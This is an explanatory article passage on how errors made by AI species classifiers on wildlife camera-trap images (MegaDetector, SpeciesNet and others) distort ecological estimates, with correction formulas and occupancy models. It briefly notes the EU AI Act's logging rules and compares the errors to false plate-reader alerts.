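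### What the European logging rules would add

The European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Suppliers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

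The name of the person who checked each match would be useful in Los Angeles, where the inspector general could not reliably tell which officers had handled a stop. But the Act does not require the log to show whether the match was correct. Its rule on storing input covers only searches that produced a match, so misses would still go unrecorded.

These duties probably do not cover ordinary plate readers, because they identify vehicles and are not mentioned in the Act's list of high-risk police uses. Live facial recognition is on the list. The duties were to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval.

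## Wildlife cameras, where the classifier's errors are measured

Ecologists often have correct answers to check software against, because they used to label every wildlife picture by hand. The inspector general in Los Angeles had no such answers for the plate readers' alerts. Ecologists can run software on the labeled pictures and check all its results, including those where it reports nothing, to count both false positives and misses. Several teams have also tested whether these errors change a survey's conclusions about the animals.

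### From a triggered camera to a species name

A camera trap is a motion-triggered camera that ecologists fix to a tree or post. One project can produce millions of pictures. Ferguson reports in *AI cuts wildlife tracking time from months to days* that a team of students at Washington State University usually needs six or seven months, and sometimes a year, to identify the animals in the pictures. Whytock, Świeżewski and colleagues (2021) write in *Robust ecological analysis of camera trap data* that they know of several large collections that nobody had analysed years after the fieldwork ended.

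The software usually works in two steps. First, a detector called MegaDetector marks animals, people and vehicles. A classifier then names the species of each marked animal. *GreenCrossingAI* (2025) quotes MegaDetector's creator, Dan Morris, as saying that in practice people mainly use the detector to remove blank images, which Ferguson puts at 60–70% of the total.

Google's SpeciesNet, a widely used classifier, has 2,498 categories and was trained on more than 65 million images. Birch and Morris (2026) report in *Where wild things roam* that it can process about 30,000 images a day on an ordinary laptop. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) explains that the system also uses the camera's location and gives a broader group when the species is uncertain.

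Birch and Morris, who work for Google, report that the system finds 99.4% of the images that contain animals. It names a species 83% of the time, and 94.5% of those names are correct. Out of 100 animals, about 78 get the right species name, five get a wrong one and 17 get only a broader group. Naming only the broader group is less informative, but it avoids some false positives.

### Accuracy at new locations

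A fixed camera photographs the same trees and rocks thousands of times, so a classifier can learn the scenery along with the animals. *Standing on Open Shoulders* cites earlier research showing that tests on new pictures from the cameras used in training greatly overstate accuracy at new locations. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which presents a model for British mammals, warns that such models "tend to learn the cameras as much as the animals".

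A classifier's accuracy can fall sharply on images from new places. In 2020, *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms* reported that a model for identifying 58 North American species was 96.8% accurate, but between 36% and 91% accurate on image collections from elsewhere.

Newer models do better but still lose accuracy on images from other collections. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) tested a classifier for African wildlife. On images like those in its training, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.991 across species. It named the right species in 90.1% of 27,678 images from other collections, and the detector found no animal in 1.6%. Accuracy hardly differed between desert, savanna and woodland, which suggests the model does not depend on one kind of background.

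Other models are less consistent. *DeepForestVisionV2* (2026) reports 89% accuracy inside African forests, 86% at the edge of a park and 72% on riverbanks.

Average accuracy can also hide complete failure on some species. *Reevaluating Automated Wildlife Species Detection* (2025) tested a general image-recognition model not adapted to camera traps. The model was right 62% of the time overall. Its accuracy was at least 90% for 48 of the 90 species, but it never recognised 26 others, largely because its fixed list of categories did not suit them.

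### Empty frames, rare animals and learned backgrounds

Most camera traps have a sensor that responds to a difference in temperature between an animal and its surroundings, but sun-warmed leaves moving in the wind can also trigger it. *Essential tools but overlooked bias* (Santoro, Gutiérrez-Zapata and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of Doñana National Park in Spain in which experts labelled 30,948 of 51,588 images as empty. Some of these may have come at the end of a burst, since the cameras took three pictures per trigger and an animal could leave before the third.

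Software can report an animal in an empty frame, for instance by classifying a stump as a boar, or label a frame empty when an animal is there. In Doñana, the second error was more common at night, when "empty" labels were much less reliable.

Human labels contain the same errors. In Doñana, experts rechecked 1,357 images that they had labelled empty but MegaDetector had not, and changed their minds about 370. Whytock and colleagues found images so dark that experts had labelled them blank, although the classifier had correctly identified a red duiker, a small antelope. After the researchers discarded uncertain labels, the classifier's output matched only 40% of the experts' blank labels. Some of the mismatches must therefore be the experts' mistakes, but the paper does not report how many.

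Rare species cause a different problem. If two animals look alike and one is ten times as common in the training images, an unsure classifier will be right more often if it names the common one, so the rare animal disappears from the results. The reverse error is less frequent but can matter more. Suppose a survey has 10,000 pictures of a common gazelle and 100 of a rare one. If the classifier mislabels 2% of the common gazelle's pictures as the rare species, it adds 200 false records to at most 100 true ones.

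Classifiers are also more likely to rely on the background when identifying rare species. Whytock and colleagues point out that a rare species may appear at only a few cameras in the training data. A classifier can then associate the species with a particular fallen log and report the species whenever that log is in view.

### Conclusions from machine and human labels

Ecologists rarely need every label to be right. They often want to estimate occupancy, the probability that a species uses a site. They divide a survey into periods, such as weeks, and record whether each camera photographed the species in each period. They can estimate how often cameras miss the species from the weeks when it goes unphotographed at sites it is known to use, and then estimate how many apparently empty sites it uses.

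Whytock and colleagues calculated the same quantities from a classifier's labels and an expert's labels for 23,868 images from Gabon. The images came from 227 camera stations not used in training. With no minimum confidence score, the classifier named the right species or group in 78% of images, but its count of species at each station still agreed well with the expert's. Once the researchers dropped labels with a confidence score below 70%, which removed about a quarter of the images, the daily activity patterns of four species did not differ significantly from those based on the expert's labels.

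The two sets of occupancy estimates agreed for three of the four species. The table compares the estimates at each station after the researchers dropped labels below 90% confidence. If the two sets agreed perfectly, the slope and the R² (the share of variation they have in common) would both be 1.

| Species | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Forest elephant | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| African golden cat | 0.79 | 0.82 |
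| Chimpanzee | 0.31 | 0.10 |

The chimpanzee result was poor at every threshold, which would have been hard to predict from the classifier's scores for single images. At the 70% threshold, its precision for chimpanzees was 83.5% and its recall 88.4%. Whytock and colleagues suspect that it missed too many chimpanzees. But its recall for golden cats was lower, at 78%, and their occupancy estimates were still good. Its precision for golden cats was 96%, so other animals misidentified as chimpanzees probably contributed to the poor chimpanzee result as well.

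A newer study used SpeciesNet without human review in Washington State, Montana's Glacier National Park and Guatemala. Ferguson reports that the results matched those from expert labels in roughly 85–90% of cases, on questions such as where animals live and which environmental factors affect them. The results differed for some rare or easily confused species, and the study covered only a small subset of the species that cameras may record. The Applied Ecologist's *Review of camera trap images by artificial intelligence produce accurate models* (2026), a summary by the researchers, recommends the method for large monitoring programmes. Morris, who co-wrote the study, helped create SpeciesNet.

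Santoro and colleagues got less encouraging results when they compared experts, online volunteers and two classifiers on images from 35 cameras in Doñana. EfficientNet was trained mostly on pictures from the same area, while DeepFaune is a general-purpose classifier. The table gives the median occupancy across the park, based on 30 days of images.

| Animals | Experts | Volunteers | EfficientNet | DeepFaune |
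|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Badgers | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Rabbits and hares | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.76 |

All four methods give similar results for deer, which are almost everywhere. For rabbits and hares, DeepFaune's labels give three times the experts' figure. That could lead the park's managers to overestimate the food available to the endangered Iberian lynx, which feeds mainly on rabbits.

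In simulations, Santoro and colleagues found that precision affected the accuracy of occupancy estimates far more than recall did. A simple calculation suggests why. If rabbits visit a site five times and the classifier recognises each visit with a probability of 0.8, it misses all five only 0.03% of the time. But if a site without rabbits produces 1,000 images, and the classifier wrongly reports a rabbit in one image in 1,000 on average, the chance of at least one false identification is 63%. A standard occupancy model treats a site with even one identification as certainly occupied.

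Bevan, Pantazis and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-based ecological analysis of camera trap images*, looked for the point at which classifier errors change ecological conclusions. They used cameras in Kenya and Nepal and tested the classifiers on later pictures from the training locations, which are easier to classify than pictures from a new site. Species counts stayed close to the experts' counts even when up to 10% of the training labels were wrong.

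Conclusions about single species were less reliable. The experts' labels showed that nilgai, a large antelope, used land outside Nepal's protected area more than the national park. None of the classifiers reproduced this result. They were trained on only 185 images of nilgai, compared with 8,715 of chital, a common deer, and they consistently reproduced the chital's preference for the park. In Kenya, many sets of machine labels suggested that Grant's gazelle favoured land near settlements, but the experts' labels did not clearly support this. The classifiers had probably confused it with Thomson's gazelle, which does favour that land and had ten times as many training images.

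A higher confidence threshold does not always solve such problems. Lonsinger, Dart and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficacy of machine learning image classification for automated occupancy-based monitoring* that raising it to 95% did not consistently improve performance. Their estimates were reliable when software only removed empty images and people identified the animals, which still reduced the manual work by 97.7%.

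### Correcting a total for known errors

If ecologists know how often a classifier is wrong, they can correct a total without finding the individual mistakes. They need its recall and its specificity, which is the share of negatives that it correctly leaves unreported. The reported share of images contains correct reports and false ones:

reported share = recall × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

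Solving this for the true share gives:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier reports foxes in 3% of images, with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. The true share is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 ÷ 0.88, or about 1.1%. In a survey of 100,000 images, the numbers would be:

| | Images with a fox | Images without a fox | Total |
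|---|---|---|---|
| Reported as fox | 1,023 | 1,977 | 3,000 |
| Not reported | 113 | 96,887 | 97,000 |
| Total | 1,136 | 98,864 | 100,000 |

The corrected total is right even though almost two-thirds of the reports are wrong. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

For a rare animal, the estimate depends heavily on the specificity. If the recall were 0.80, the estimate would rise only from 1.1% to 1.3%. But a specificity of 0.97 would reduce it to zero, and a specificity of 0.99 would double it to 2.2%. With a specificity of 0.96, the formula gives a negative number of foxes, a sign that one of the inputs is wrong.

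Researchers therefore have to measure the classifier's specificity precisely. If experts check 1,000 images without foxes and find 20 false reports, the false-positive rate is 2%, with a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points, and the true share of images with foxes could be from about 0.2% to 2.1%. With 10,000 images and 200 false reports, that range narrows to 0.8–1.4%.

### Occupancy models that allow for false positives

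The formula corrects a total but does not show which sites have foxes. To estimate that, ecologists can extend the occupancy model. The standard version assumes that a species is never recorded where it is absent. *A classification‐occupancy model based on automatically identified species data* explains that, under this assumption, false positives make a species seem more widespread than it is and can distort conclusions about its habitat needs.

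The extended model has three unknowns: the probability ψ that a site is occupied, the probability p that the software reports the species in a given week at an occupied site, and the probability q that it does so at an unoccupied one. For a site with reports in y out of K weeks:

P(y reports) = C × [ψ × p^y × (1 − p)^(K − y) + (1 − ψ) × q^y × (1 − q)^(K − y)]

C is the number of ways to arrange y reports among K weeks. The first term in the brackets covers occupied sites, and the second covers unoccupied ones. The probability that a site is occupied is the first term divided by the sum of both. The table uses a five-week survey with ψ = 0.3, p = 0.6 and q = 0.05, and compares the result with a standard model in which q is zero.

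| Weeks with a report | Standard model | Model with false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 14% |
| 2 | 100% | 82% |
| 3 | 100% | 99% |

A single report is weak evidence in the extended model, while three reports are strong, because false ones rarely occur in three separate weeks.

The reports alone are not always enough to estimate p and q. The equation gives the same result when p is swapped with q and ψ with 1 − ψ. For example, the data would fit equally well if 30% of sites were occupied, or if 70% were occupied and the software reported the species mainly where it was absent. Ecologists can rule out the second possibility by assuming that p is larger than q or, better, by having experts confirm some of the reports.

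Even then, the calculation may fail. *Mislabeled and Misunderstood*, a study of large mammals in India, describes false-positive models that did not reach a reliable solution. The researchers returned to the standard model and counted uncertain records as if nobody had seen the animal. This removed most false positives, but also some genuine sightings.

Other researchers try to make better use of human checks. *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data* (2026) combines the classifier's confidence scores with manual labels, and *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys* (2026) is about choosing which records people review.

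### When error rates differ between sites

Both methods can fail if the classifier makes more errors at some sites than at others. In this invented example, foxes appear in 1% of images at each of two sites, and recall is 0.90 at both. Moving grass causes more false reports at the second site. An ecologist who has measured only the average specificity, 0.98, applies it to both sites.

| | Sheltered site | Grassy site | Both together |
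|---|---|---|---|
| Actual specificity | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Reported share | 1.9% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Corrected share | −0.1% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| True share | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The total is correct, but the comparison between the sites is wrong. The ecologist would conclude that foxes live in grassland and avoid sheltered places, when only the number of false reports differs.

The occupancy model has the same weakness. In the example above, where q was 0.05, two weeks with a report meant an 82% chance that the site was occupied. If q at that site is really 0.20, the chance is only 33%.

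The riverbank results of *DeepForestVisionV2* suggest that such differences occur in practice. In Doñana, the two classifiers overestimated wild boar where they were scarce and underestimated them where they were common, so no single correction would have fixed the map. *Modelling heterogeneity in the classification process in multi‐species distribution models* describes a model whose error rates can vary with measured conditions. This helps only if someone has recorded the conditions that affect the error rates and checked enough images under each of them. For a new site, that means labelling some of its own pictures before relying on the results.

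### Why a corrected total can't settle a single case

In the fox survey, the formula shows that about 1,977 of the 3,000 reports are false, but not which ones. An ecologist who wants the total can subtract that number. If the reports were alerts about stolen cars, each would have roughly a 34% chance of being right before anyone checked it, and correcting the total afterwards would not undo the wrongful stops.

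Knowing the error rate can't clear anyone either. A driver whose car triggers an alert can't prove that the alert is wrong by showing that most alerts are, because some do involve stolen cars. The absence of an alert is also only limited evidence that a suspect's car did not pass the camera, because the system, with a recall of 0.90, misses one wanted car in ten.

Repeated reports may not prove that an identification is correct either. A classifier can mistake the same stump for a fox every week, just as New York's faulty map led to repeated tickets for the same legally parked cars.
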